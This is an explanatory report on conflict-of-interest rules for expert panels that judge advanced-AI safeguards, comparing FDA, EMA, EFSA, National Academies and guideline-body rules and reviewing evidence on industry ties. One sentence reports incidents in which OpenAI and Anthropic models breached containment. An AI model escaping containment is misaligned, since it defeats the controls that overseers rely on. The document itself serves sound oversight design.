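# Conflict-of-interest rules for expert panels that judge safety measures for advanced AI

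## What the panels judge and what counts as a conflict of interest

Conflict-of-interest rules set out which personal interests experts must disclose before giving official advice, and what happens when an interest bears on that advice. Medicine has had such rules for decades. Governments and international bodies now need them for panels that judge the safety of advanced AI, because many of the people who understand the technology best have worked for, invested in or taken support from the few companies that build the most capable models.

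A government might ask a panel of twelve experts whether a developer's safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with a cyberattack, are good enough for the release of a new model. One member is an engineer who worked for the developer until two years ago and helped design an earlier version of those filters, so she probably understands them better than anyone else on the panel. She also holds shares in the developer that she received as part of her pay. The company is not listed on a stock exchange, and she has not yet had a chance to sell them. Her shares will probably gain value if the panel approves the safeguards and the release goes ahead, and may lose value if it objects. Nobody has any reason to think she is dishonest, but whoever writes the panel's rules still has to decide whether she takes part, and on what terms.

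### The bodies that give such judgements

No major panel today has quite this role, since none can stop a release by itself. The closest is the scientific panel under the EU's AI Act, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 experts, most of them academics. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The United Nations General Assembly created a panel of 40 in August 2025 to assess how AI is changing people's lives. Its reports inform a dialogue between governments. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's preliminary report contained no declarations of members' interests. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has an advisory panel drawn from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN.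 The panel advises Bengio, and the report can record dissenting views, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice on its procedures. Outside evaluators also test developers' models and safety measures, often with access or money from the developers. The AI Office wants these evaluators to be free of a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (October 2026) describes the Office's work on a system for scoring their independence.

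The EU panel's opinions can have legal consequences. Its main instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete EU-wide risk or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert allows the Commission to demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request measures. The Commission can also respond by designating the model as one with systemic risk, which requires the developer to assess risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs a simple majority of the members, or 31 votes when all 60 seats are full. Without an alert, a rapporteur (the member who leads a task) can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if a third of the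 panel agrees. By late November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had breached containment.

### Primary interest, secondary interest, undue influence

Many medical policies draw their definition of a conflict of interest from *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), which Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, published in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. His later chapter *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2004) defines a conflict as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, built on his work in a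 2009 report. Its second chapter, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, describes a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. Thompson's *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009) is slightly stricter, requiring that people reasonably believe the risk is "substantial".

A drafter who includes that adjective screens out some trivial interests before anyone calls them conflicts. Without it, a free lunch from a developer can count as a conflict, and the panel's officials have to separate serious conflicts from trivial ones afterwards.

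The *primary interest* is the purpose of the professional activity. A doctor's primary interest is the patient's welfare, and a researcher's is the integrity of the research. An AI safety panel member's primary interest is to judge soundly, on the public's behalf, whether a safety measure is adequate.

A *secondary interest* is anything else the person might want from the decision, such as money, promotion, recognition, or a favour to a friend or former student. Most are legitimate, and Thompson calls some a desirable part of professional life. A secondary interest has *undue* influence when it outweighs the primary interest in the decision.

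Rules focus on money, though neither Thompson nor the National Academies think it more corrupting than ambition or friendship. Money is easier to count and compare, so officials can regulate it more fairly. The National Academies add that companies exert influence mainly through money, because they cannot give rewards such as prestigious scientific prizes. This second argument is weaker for AI, because a developer can offer a researcher early access to an unreleased model, which may be as valuable as a prize for some careers.

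### A description of a situation

On this definition, the engineer has a conflict of interest from the moment the panel takes up her former employer's model, whatever she says in the meeting. The finding is based on her circumstances and on general experience of how people behave in them, and implies nothing about her motives. The National Academies report that physicians and researchers are still sometimes offended, and that some institutions have switched to softer phrases such as "relationships with industry". The Academies advise against such phrases because they hide the risk.

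People who are told they have a conflict tend either to say that they would never let money sway them or to ask the panel to ignore their finances and judge the quality of their arguments. Officials usually cannot establish anybody's motives. A serious attempt would be intrusive and slow, and the person may not know their own motives, since influence can work without awareness. Judging the arguments alone is also a problem, because most of the people the decision affects cannot assess them, and those who can may only be able to do so after the harm has occurred. This seems at least as true of AI safeguards as of drugs, since a filter's weakness may come to light only when somebody exploits it.

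Both answers also overlook that the rules exist to sustain public confidence in the panel's judgement as well as to protect its integrity. A correct verdict from a panel whose members hold large shareholdings may still persuade few people, particularly when the decision is close and outsiders have to take the panel's word for it.

### How severe a conflict is

Thompson and the National Academies judge the severity of a conflict by how likely the secondary interest is to influence the decision and how serious the harm would be if it did. They divide each factor into three sub-factors.

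| Sub-factor | What makes the conflict more severe | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| *Likelihood:* value of the secondary interest | A larger gain, relative to typical income in the profession | Shares in a small biotechnology company whose value hangs on one trial |
| *Likelihood:* scope of the relationship | A longer and closer association | Years on a company's scientific advisory board, compared with a single speaking fee |
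| *Likelihood:* extent of discretion | More latitude in important decisions | The principal investigator of a trial, compared with a laboratory technician |
| *Harm:* value of the primary interest | A weightier goal at risk | The welfare of the patients in a trial |
| *Harm:* scope of the consequences | More people who bear the effects | A practice guideline that sets care for millions |
| *Harm:* extent of accountability | Less independent review of the decision | A judgement that no unconflicted colleague checks |

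An official can use these considerations to decide what to ask about the engineer, though they don't produce a number. Her shares might be worth a few months of an academic salary or twenty years of it, and that comparison is more informative than the sum alone. A low value does not rule out a conflict, because social science research suggests that even small gifts can influence decisions. Her job has ended, which limits the scope of the relationship, but she has a stake in the company's fortunes for as long as she keeps the shares.

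An expert's discretion depends on both her subject and her role. Work that closely follows standard methods leaves less room for improper influence, but a panel that judges AI safeguards has few settled standards to follow. A rapporteur who drafts the opinion also has much more latitude than one voter among sixty. The Commission can respond by taking possible conflicts into account when it assigns members of the EU panel to a task.

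A wrong approval could harm everyone within reach of the model. Accountability can differ with the direction of the error. When the EU panel issues an alert, the AI Office examines the matter, so an alert influenced by a member's bias gets a second check. When the panel wrongly stays silent, its silence doesn't prompt a review, though the AI Office may still look into the model for its own reasons. A panel member who is a shareholder has an incentive to stay silent, and that error is less likely to be reviewed.

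The value of the primary interest can also be a reason to keep a conflicted expert. Thompson gives the example of a scientist who discovered a treatment and holds the patent on it. Letting that scientist help design the trial may be the only way to make the results scientifically valid. The engineer's knowledge of the filters gives her a similar claim, at least to answer the panel's questions, though her claim to vote is much less clear.

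### Ties, perceptions and opinions

A *tie* is any financial, professional or personal link between an expert and a developer. Whether a tie is a conflict depends on the panel's task. The engineer's shares matter a great deal when the panel judges her former employer and hardly at all when it schedules meetings. They may well matter when it judges a competitor, because a delay to the competitor could help the company she part-owns. A policy therefore needs the word "tie" for the facts experts declare and the word "conflict" for what officials conclude from those facts and the task.

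Barring panel members from employment with developers does not rule out every conflict of interest. Under the EU regulation, a panel member may not, during the term of office, be an employee of a provider (the Act's word for a developer) or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. A former employee who has kept her shares meets the first condition. It is debatable whether her shares involve a contract of the kind covered by the second. Either way, she must list them in her public declaration of interests, which covers any interest that might compromise her independence.

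Many policies distinguish *actual* from *perceived* conflicts. Thompson and the National Academies think this is a mistake. Every conflict is partly a matter of appearance, because outsiders cannot know a decision-maker's motives. If "actual" means that the shares distorted the engineer's vote, then the word describes misconduct, which calls for a different procedure. A separate class of "perceived" conflicts also invites officials to treat them as minor, or lets anyone with a suspicion raise one against proper conduct. The EU regulation keeps a version of the distinction, since members must declare interests that may compromise their independence or "may reasonably be perceived" to do so. This does little harm as a test of what to declare, but it would work badly as a test of whom to remove unless the rules also stated which circumstances make a perception reasonable.

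A settled opinion is not in itself a conflict of interest. A researcher who has argued for years that a certain kind of safeguard cannot work has a view on the question the panel must answer. She may be hard to persuade, but a view about the primary interest is not a secondary interest. The distinction is less clear when her reputation or next grant depends on being right, because Thompson counts recognition and advancement among secondary interests. Even so, rules that treated opinions like shareholdings would bar most people who have thought about the subject and draw attention away from actual shareholdings.

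The UN panel has already faced a complaint of this sort. Tucker and colleagues observe that its report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, in line with the research agendas of some prominent members. They say they do not doubt those members' integrity. They ask the panel to explain how it chose and ranked its topics and to show where members disagree, which seem the right remedies when the concern is members' opinions.

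The National Academies distinguish two further problems. In a *conflict of obligation*, a person owes two incompatible duties, as when a doctor must keep a patient's infection confidential and also protect other people from it. An expert who promised a developer secrecy in order to test a model, and who now owes the panel her full knowledge, arguably has such a conflict, and selling shares would not resolve it. A *conflict of commitment* concerns whether a member with a demanding post elsewhere gives the panel enough time and effort.

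### The responses

Rules on conflicts draw on a small set of responses, and most policies combine several.

- *Disclosure* makes a tie known to the appointing body or the public while the expert takes part in full.
- *Recusal* keeps the expert on the panel but out of a given discussion, draft or vote.
- *Exclusion* means that the appointing body does not appoint the expert, or removes her, because of a tie.
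- A *waiver* is a written decision to let an expert take part despite a tie that would normally bar her.
- *Divestment* means that the expert gives up the financial interest, usually by selling it.

Thompson holds that more severe conflicts should get stricter responses. Some disclosure, at least to an official, has to come before any other response, because nobody can forbid or manage an interest they do not know about. He also warns that the middle course of "managing" a conflict turns into permission unless someone independent oversees it.

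### What is unusual about AI

The framework comes from medicine and is harder to apply to AI for several reasons. One is that only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. A panel on a new heart drug might hope to find a cardiologist whose ties are all to companies with no stake in the outcome. This is harder in AI because a verdict on one developer also affects its competitors, and a verdict on a method they all use affects every developer.

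Shareholdings are a second difficulty. Developers commonly pay staff partly in shares, and if the company is private and its value has grown fast, a former employee can hold shares worth far more than an academic salary after a few years' work. She may also be unable to sell them when she likes, so she may not be able to divest, which would be the simplest remedy.

Willing candidates for these panels are evidently not scarce, although people often say the pool of experts is small. Metro.cz's *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci*, a Czech news report, quotes a university spokesman who said more than 1,000 people applied for the EU panel's 60 seats. People who know from the inside how a leading developer's safeguards work are probably much scarcer, and most of them learned it while working for a developer or under an agreement with one. Some experts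 also serve on more than one body. Bengio, for example, chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the EU panel.

The last difference is that only the developers can release most of the evidence a panel would want to see. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, by May 2026 OpenAI had offered the Commission access to one model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had led to no access. The AI Office has since sent both companies formal requests for information, but it still depends on them for the answers. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN panel warns against developers' assessments of their own systems but bases many of its claims about capability on evidence from developers or people close to them.

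When the EU panel obtains a developer's information through a formal request, the regulation also requires it to be kept confidential to the members working on that task, normally a rapporteur and two contributors. If one of those three has a conflict, the 57 colleagues who may later vote on an alert have little way to notice a biased reading of the documents.

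## The rules that medical and scientific panels use

Organisations that write clinical guidelines, agencies that assess drugs and food, and academies that advise governments on science have had conflict-of-interest rules for years, and anyone drafting rules for an AI safety panel can borrow from them. All these bodies look into experts' ties before the work starts. They differ in how large a tie must be to count, how long it counts after it ends, what happens to the expert, and who decides. The engineer with the unsold shares, whose job at the developer ended two years ago, might be allowed to vote under some of these rules but only to answer questions under others.

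### Clinical guidelines

Clinical guidelines recommend how doctors should treat a condition, and the specialists who know it best often work with the companies that make its treatments. The Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards allow for panels that sometimes cannot do without such people. Members with conflicts may make up only a minority of the panel, and neither the chair nor a co-chair may have one. Candidates declare their interests in writing before selection, and the remedies include divestment and exclusion, according to the summary in *Standards for Trustworthy Clinical Practice Guidelines (CPG)* in the AAO-HNS Bulletin, a publication for American ear, nose and throat surgeons. The standards set no minimum sum or fixed look-back period, so the organisation that convenes the panel must decide which ties matter.

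Most respondents to the survey in *Needs assessment for updating IOM standards for trustworthy clinical practice guidelines* wanted the standards updated, and the management of conflicts of interest was among the main areas for revision. Respondents did not agree on who should update the standards.

The Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline producers, published nine principles in 2015. According to the limbic, a medical news site, the first is that guideline producers should make "all possible efforts" to leave out people with direct financial conflicts or relevant indirect ones. The network concedes that some panels cannot avoid including such people. A conflicted expert with special knowledge may then join the discussion of individual topics, but nobody with a direct financial conflict may help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation. If the chair must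 be someone with a conflict, a co-chair without conflicts leads the panel. An oversight committee writes and applies the rules.

The Institute of Medicine limits how many conflicted members a panel can have, while the network limits what they can do. On a panel of twelve, the Institute's standard allows up to five conflicted members with full votes. If those five agree, they need only two more votes for a majority of seven.

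A cap of this kind would be weaker still on the EU's scientific panel for AI. An alert needs 31 of the 60 votes, so a member who abstains or is recused has the same effect as one who votes against. If 29 members, still a minority, had conflicts and abstained, all 31 others would have to vote for the alert. The network's principle avoids this problem only if the panel also requires a majority of the members entitled to vote, rather than of all 60.

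The engineer could therefore vote under the Institute's standards as one of the minority of members with conflicts of interest, though she would be urged to sell her shares. Under the network's principles, she could explain the filters to the panel but not help decide the verdict.

The World Health Organization gives its staff more discretion. Its experts complete a declaration form that covers jobs, consulting and research support from the past four years. The staff then choose between full participation with disclosure, exclusion from part of the work, and exclusion from all of it.

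### US drug advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes advice from outside committees on whether to approve drugs and medical devices, but it makes the final decisions. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars government employees from matters that could affect their financial interests unless the agency grants a waiver. The statute also covers the outside experts on these committees, whom the law treats as "special government employees". The FDA (2008) gave its staff a flowchart for applying the statute.

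Before looking at any member's finances, staff ask whether the meeting's outcome will have a "direct and predictable effect" on the finances of any organisation. A direct effect requires a close causal link between the decision and the gain or loss, and a predictable effect requires a real, rather than speculative, possibility that it will occur. The size of the effect does not matter at this stage. Staff then list the organisations concerned, including the makers of closely competing products, and send the list to each member with a disclosure form.

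A member's own financial interests count, as do those of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, a prospective employer, and any organisation the member works for or helps to run. Staff then apply exemptions, such as those for diversified funds and small holdings of securities. Any remaining interest disqualifies the member unless she gets a waiver.

Under the guidance, a member ordinarily cannot have a waiver if the disqualifying interests of the member, her spouse and her minor children total more than $50,000, although the head of the agency can make an exception. Staff count a continuing contract by the year, so a five-year consultancy worth $100,000 counts as $20,000. The FDA explained in its notice of the guidance that the financial interests of a member's employer, such as a university, do not count toward the limit.

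A member below the limit still has to bring "essential expertise". Staff have to show more than inconvenience, but not that the committee would fail without her. In most cases they also record their search for an equally qualified person with fewer conflicts. A waiver can allow her to speak without voting. Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007 and repealed the cap in 2012, but later FDA guidance makes clear that the basic prohibition remained in place.

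The agency's earlier criteria, from 2000, used tables that combined the type of interest, the member's level of involvement, the type of meeting and several other factors. They were so complex, and left so much to discretion, that offices within the agency struggled to reach consistent results. An older handbook barred waivers for interests above $100,000 or 25% of the member's net worth, according to The Tan Sheet's *FDA ADVISORY COMMITTEE MEMBER CONFLICT-OF-INTEREST WAIVER THRESHOLD*. The net-worth limit may suit AI researchers better than a flat sum. Someone with a net worth of $100,000, including $40,000 of shares in one company, would pass the $50,000 test even though two-fifths of her wealth depended on that company.

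Past ties matter much less under these rules, because the financial test covers only interests that a person holds now. If the engineer's shares are worth more than $50,000, she is normally excluded from the meeting on her former employer's safeguards. She is probably also excluded from meetings on rival models, because shares in a competitor count too. If she sold all her shares the week before, the financial test would no longer exclude her. Officials could still ask whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt her impartiality, but they would have no fixed period to apply.

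### One developer's safeguard or a standard for all

US law reserves its strictest treatment for decisions about named companies. It recognises three levels of generality:

- A *particular matter involving specific parties* concerns identified companies or people, as when a committee considers one firm's application to sell a drug.
- A *particular matter of general applicability* concerns a "discrete and identifiable class", such as all the makers of one type of product.
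- A broad policy question affects so many different organisations that the statute does not apply. The FDA gives the example of a meeting about a template for press releases on product recalls.

Section 208 applies to the first two, which differ in what the FDA is willing to waive. Where a matter involves specific parties, the agency's guidance rules out a waiver for a member who leads, or will lead, company-funded research on the product under review or on a competing product for the same use. A head of department whose staff do the research is also ineligible if she draws salary support from it, helps design the trials or reviews their data. These bars do not apply to matters of general applicability.

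Deciding whether one developer's filters are good enough for a release is a matter involving specific parties, while writing a standard for how all developers should test such filters is a matter of general applicability. A discussion of how AI may change the labour market would usually be broad policy, and it would make little sense to exclude a member from it because she owns shares in a developer.

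A panel that judges a single developer needs stricter rules than one that sets standards. A vote on one company's release can directly and visibly affect that company's share price, whereas the effects of a standard spread across the industry and depend on how each firm responds. A panelist who used to work for the company may also have to assess her own work, or that of people she managed. Finally, outsiders can usually read a draft standard and object to a slanted clause before it takes effect, but a verdict on one safeguard may rest on confidential documents that nobody outside the panel will see.

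The case for including conflicted experts is also stronger when a panel is writing a standard. The panel needs to know how several developers build their systems, and much of that knowledge comes from having worked for them. One member's bias towards her former employer's approach can also be offset by a colleague's bias towards another firm's, but this doesn't help when a panel is judging whether a particular filter works.

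A biased standard could still do more damage than a single wrong approval, because it may govern every new model for years. A standard would also apply to very few companies. If a draft requires a technique that one leading developer already uses and its three rivals do not, it will affect them much as a verdict on named companies would. A drafter could reasonably bar current shareholders from voting on both standards and decisions about named companies, and relax the rules on former employees and grant-holders only for standards. It would help if officials followed the FDA and classified the question before reading members' declarations, when they have less reason to choose the category that lets a favoured expert stay.

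### European regulators

Two EU agencies rely more on fixed rules. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks in food. Both turn away experts who currently work for the companies their work affects or own shares of any value in them.

*European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024), in force since May 2025, restricts experts according to the kind of tie, how recent it is, and the expert's role. The agency publishes the combinations in a grid, and these rows are a selection from it.

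| Tie to a drug company | Chair of a scientific committee | Rapporteur | Ordinary committee member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current job or shares | No involvement | No involvement | No involvement |
| Job that ended within three years | May not chair | May not lead work on the company's products | Takes no part in matters on the company's products |
| Current investigator on a company's trial | May not chair | May not lead work on that product or others for the same condition | Takes no part in matters on that product or others for the same condition |
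| Current company grant to the member's institution for her work | Steps aside for the company's products | May not lead work on the company's products | Full part |
| Spouse, parent or child with a current job or shares | Steps aside for the company's products | May not lead work on the company's products | Takes no part in matters on the company's products |
| Shares since sold | Full part | Full part | Full part |

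If the engineer sold her shares, these rules would let her join a committee and work on other companies' products immediately, but she would take no part in anything concerning her former employer for another year. A grid lets an official give her this answer in minutes, and two officials should give her the same one. It can also produce odd results in borderline cases, since selling shares immediately ends the restriction that comes with them, while a short consultancy on general matters counts for three years.

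Some of the definitions would carry over to AI almost unchanged. "Financial interests" include stock options and restricted stock units, which are companies' promises to give shares to staff. An organisation that controls a drug company, or has significant influence over its decisions, counts as a drug company itself. Under a similar clause for AI, a technology firm with a large stake in a developer might count as a developer too. Members must also tell the agency as soon as they intend to take a job in industry, even before they sign a contract, and their work for the agency stops that day.

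The agency can call an expert it cannot do without as an *expert witness*, who gives written or oral testimony but does not join the committee or take part in its deliberations or conclusions. When the topic is a company's product, the witness attends only the part of the meeting at which the company is present, and the company may also question the witness. This may be the best fit for the engineer, because the panel would get her knowledge of the filters and her old employer could correct her in front of the members.

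EMA revised the policy after judgments from the EU's Court of Justice. It wanted to rule out doubts about the objective impartiality of its assessments, according to its *Revised rules on handling of competing interests published*. The revision set every cooling-off period at three years and banned current jobs, advisory roles and financial interests in medical device companies, according to EMA's *Revision of Policy 0044* (2025).

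EFSA is stricter about current ties and more lenient about past ones. In its June 2024 policy, EFSA calls current jobs and investments in affected companies a "red line", whatever their size. A job in the food industry excludes an expert even if it is unrelated to her panel's subject. The detailed rules are in EFSA's *Decision of the Executive Director of the European Food Safety Authority* (2025). Experts declare ties from the past five years, but most ties bar them for only two years after they end, and only when they overlap with the panel's task. A former industry employee can join such a panel after two years but can chair it only after five.

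The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament complained about an earlier version of the rules because the agency had rejected a five-year cooling-off period. The agency had argued that it would lose too many experts if it adopted one.

Under these rules the engineer would be excluded for as long as she held her shares. If she had no shares, her two-year waiting period would be nearly over, but she would still face the agency's ban on reviewing one's own work. An expert cannot join a panel if her own work is its main subject. If the work is only part of a larger body of evidence, she can join but must miss the discussion of it. The engineer's role would therefore depend largely on whether the panel was judging the new filter alone or also the older version she helped to design.

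The food agency also classifies roles by income, so that people cannot disguise a job by giving it another name. A seat on a scientific advisory board counts as consultancy if it provides more than 5% of an expert's annual earnings, and as employment if it provides more than 25%. Officials first add up all payments from the same organisation, so a company cannot stay under either limit by splitting one salary into several fees.

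The Executive Director can waive the conflict-of-interest rules only for experts in working groups and peer-review meetings, which prepare or check assessments, and never for someone with a current industry job or investment in an affected company. The agency must first look for an alternative expert, and must conclude that the person's knowledge is essential and that inviting them as a *hearing expert* would not be enough. A hearing expert, much like EMA's witness, presents information and answers questions but does not draft, deliberate or vote. An expert with a waiver may discuss and draft but may not chair or act as rapporteur, and the published assessment records the waiver.

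### Industry's share of research funding

Few scientists could serve if any industry grant disqualified them, so EFSA sets a ceiling. An expert has a conflict if more than 25% of the research money in the panel's field, over the previous two years, came from private sources. The expert does the calculation herself, and the agency gives a worked example:

1. She adds up the research funds that she manages (€200,000) and those that her institution receives or manages for her benefit (€500,000). She does the same for close family members (€50,000 and €250,000). The total is €1,000,000.
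2. She separates the research in the panel's field (€200,000) from all the rest (€800,000).
3. She works out how much of the €200,000 is private. If it is €60,000, the share is 30% and she has a conflict. If it is €40,000, the share is 20% and she does not.

The second step matters most because €60,000 would be only 6% of her whole portfolio, and an expert with large public grants in unrelated fields could take a lot of industry money without reaching the ceiling. Counting only funding in the panel's field prevents this, but someone then has to decide where that field begins and ends. For AI, that decision will often be contentious. For example, research on how models represent concepts internally might or might not belong to the same field as research on filters that block dangerous requests.

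EFSA justifies the 25% ceiling by saying that scientists' job is to do research and that the EU itself encourages public-private partnerships. Private contributions to publicly funded programmes do not count towards the ceiling. Greens/EFA called the threshold questionable and objected more strongly to treating such partnerships as free of risk. The ceiling also does not depend on the amount of money involved. A field budget of €1,000,000 may include €240,000 of company money, but a budget of €10,000 may not include €3,000, even though the larger sum probably pays somebody's salary.

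EMA judges a company grant to an expert's institution by the expert's role on the panel, so the grant restricts a chair or rapporteur but not an ordinary member. The US National Academies judge such a grant by its terms.

### Science assessments: conflict and bias

Academies that write reports for governments usually want a range of views on a panel, so the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) treats bias separately from financial conflicts. It excludes candidates who have a current financial conflict. Candidates with strong views can still serve unless no new evidence or discussion could change their minds, and the Academies may appoint someone with a contrasting view for balance.

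The test for a financial conflict resembles the FDA's. The committee's work must be able to affect the interest "directly and predictably". Assets below $15,000 and diversified funds do not count, but any amount of income does, so a $500 consulting fee is a conflict and $14,000 of shares is not. Research support is also a conflict unless the funder awarded it on merit and did not restrict how the work is done or published. This research-support rule seems useful to copy for AI because it would separate an open grant competition run by a developer from a project whose results the developer can withhold.

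Past ties do not exclude anyone, but members must disclose any from the past five years, along with publications and public statements in which they took a position on a central issue. They must also disclose links to organisations that have taken such a position. This would cover a researcher who advises a campaign group on AI risk as well as one who advises a developer. The Academies include this information in the committee's report.

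The Academies allow a conflicted member only if they cannot find anyone else who has the required expertise, is available and has no conflict. They then describe the conflict on their website when the committee forms, and again in its report. The Academies would exclude the engineer if her shares were worth $15,000 or more, unless they found nobody else who understood the filters. They would disclose her old job in the report, but it would have no other effect.

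The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of academies, doubts that fixed rules can work. It argues that a position that looks like a conflict may bring needed knowledge, and that what is unacceptable on one panel may be desirable on another. Under the partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* (January 2026), the national academy that nominates an expert considers whether she or her organisation could profit from the panel's conclusions, whether her past positions suggest that she cannot respect other views, and whether anyone has accused her of professional misconduct. Prospective members then sign a statement that they have no unacceptable conflicts. The statement does not cover bias, which the partnership considers too subjective for it to judge.

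The argument for this approach is that the nominating academy, unlike a distant secretariat, knows the candidate. But the academy has an interest in seeing its candidate appointed, and it does not return the completed checklist, so critics have no record to examine afterwards. That seems tolerable for a broad report on science policy, but much less so for a verdict that could delay a company's product.

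The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has a committee of senior IPCC officials and legal experts from its two parent UN bodies to review conflicts of interest. A standing committee can build up consistent precedents, though its members may have to judge close colleagues. Like the National Academies, the IPCC does not regard a sincerely held view as a conflict if the person holding it has nothing to gain from it.

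### What medicine has and AI lacks

These rules depend on facts about medicine that may not hold for AI, most importantly the number of companies. EMA can exclude a former employee from reviewing one company's products and still use her for most of the agenda. If four or five developers make nearly all the models a panel reviews, the same restriction would exclude her from much of the work. The FDA also treats shares in a company's competitors as a conflict, so shares in any one developer would disqualify a member from judging all of them, which is close to EFSA's red line.

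Medical rules also limit restrictions to particular products and diseases, so a cardiologist with a tie to one heart drug can still assess a cancer drug. General-purpose models have no obvious equivalent to a disease. A drafter might use the type of safeguard instead. The rule would then exclude an expert with a tie to one developer's filters from decisions about other developers' filters, but not from decisions about cybersecurity. That division is less reliable than the medical one because a release usually depends on all the safeguards together.

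A third missing element is a public record of payments. *Reporting of conflicts of interest and of sponsorship of guidelines in anaesthesiology* notes that the US Sunshine Act of 2010 aims to make links between industry and doctors public. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, a study of Danish guidelines, suggests that public lists with legal force could help guideline bodies check that experts have disclosed everything. AI developers have no comparable duty to publish what they pay outside researchers, so panel officials have little to check declarations against.

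Dollar thresholds also work only if a holding can be priced. Shares in a listed drug company are easy to price, but the last price that investors paid for shares in a private developer may be months out of date. A member whose stake was worth $12,000 in spring may be over the National Academies' limit by autumn without buying more shares.

### The rules compared

| Rules | Smallest tie that counts | Past ties | Usual response | Who decides |
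|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine (2011) | No fixed sum | No fixed period | Conflicted members only in a minority and never as chair | The body that convenes the panel |
| Guidelines International Network (2015) | Any direct financial conflict | No fixed period | May discuss but not decide | An oversight committee |
| FDA | Any current interest outside the exemptions; above $50,000, normally no waiver | No fixed period; case-by-case impartiality test | Exclusion from the meeting, unless waived | Agency staff; the head of the agency above $50,000 |
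| EMA | Any current job or shares | Three years for jobs, consulting and trials; none for sold shares | Full bar for current ties, recusal for most past ones | The agency's secretariat |
| EFSA | Any current job or shares; research funding more than 25% private | Declared for five years, mostly counted for two | Exclusion from the panel | Screening officers and the legal service; the Executive Director for waivers |
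| National Academies | Assets of $15,000; any income | Disclosed for five years | Exclusion for current ties, disclosure for past ones | The Academies |
| InterAcademy Partnership | No fixed sum | No fixed period | Case by case | The partnership, on the nominating academy's advice |

The broadest disagreement is over how much to leave to judgement. Fixed rules are quick and predictable, and officials who apply them don't have to tell an eminent scientist that they personally doubt her independence. They also exclude some people who would have done the job well. Case-by-case review can keep those people, but it needs officials with time, knowledge and enough standing to refuse someone. Writing every consideration into the rules is a risky way to seek the benefits of both approaches, as the FDA's abandoned tables show.

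Bodies that set a minimum value for financial holdings accept that they should not lose a good expert over a trivial one. EFSA sets no minimum for shares, so it never has to argue about what they are worth. For AI panels, having no minimum would avoid the difficulty of pricing private shares, but setting one could help retain people with inside knowledge, who are scarce.

American rules mostly stop counting a tie when it ends, while European rules count it for another two or three years. Ending the restriction at once rewards people for selling their shares or leaving their jobs, which the rules are meant to encourage. A waiting period allows for loyalties and friendships that outlast a contract, and for the chance that someone left a company in order to judge it.

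The models also differ in what they restrict. The Institute of Medicine restricts the make-up of the whole panel, EMA restricts the roles an individual may hold, and the Guidelines International Network restricts who takes part in decisions. A panel might combine these by letting a former employee speak, barring her from drafting or voting on matters involving her old firm, and limiting how many members have such ties.

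Finally, the rules differ on exceptions. EFSA never grants one for a current industry job or investment in an affected company, while the National Academies will grant one for any conflict if they can find nobody else, and then publish it. An absolute ban protects officials from pressure to declare a well-connected candidate indispensable. The Academies' approach lets them appoint the only person who understands a system, but they must then defend that appointment in public.

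## What the evidence shows about ties, votes and disclosure

Conflict-of-interest rules are based on the assumption that a tie to a company makes an expert judge its products more favourably. Rules that rely on disclosure add a second assumption, that people who know about the tie will allow for it. Researchers have tested both assumptions, almost always in medicine or in laboratory games. Experts with ties give somewhat more favourable verdicts on average, but it is unclear how much of the difference the ties cause. Disclosure made advice worse in some experiments and better in others, depending mainly on whether the adviser could have avoided the conflict.

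### Ties and favourable recommendations

The broadest evidence comes from a review for Cochrane, a network that pools medical research. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) covers 21 studies that compared how often documents by authors with and without financial conflicts recommended a drug or device.

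The review expresses the difference as a relative risk. A value of 1.20 means that favourable recommendations were 1.2 times as common in documents with conflicts as in those without. If the 95% interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference. The last column gives the number of conflicted documents someone would have to read, instead of unconflicted ones, to find one extra favourable recommendation.

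| Type of document | Documents pooled (four studies each) | Relative risk | 95% interval | Number to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 | 9.1 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 | 7.7 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 | 2.3 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 | 8.3 |

The advisory committee figures correspond to a rise from roughly 65% favourable votes to 78% when at least one member had a conflict. All four estimates are above 1, but every interval includes 1. Combining the four types, the reviewers found a relative risk of 1.26 (interval 1.09 to 1.44). They had not planned that analysis in advance, and it required treating editorials and committee votes as comparable.

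The estimate for opinion pieces is the largest and the least precise. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that opinion writers have more room for interpretation than guideline panels, which increasingly follow standard methods. If that is right, a panel judging AI safeguards may resemble opinion writers more than guideline panels, because it has few settled standards to follow.

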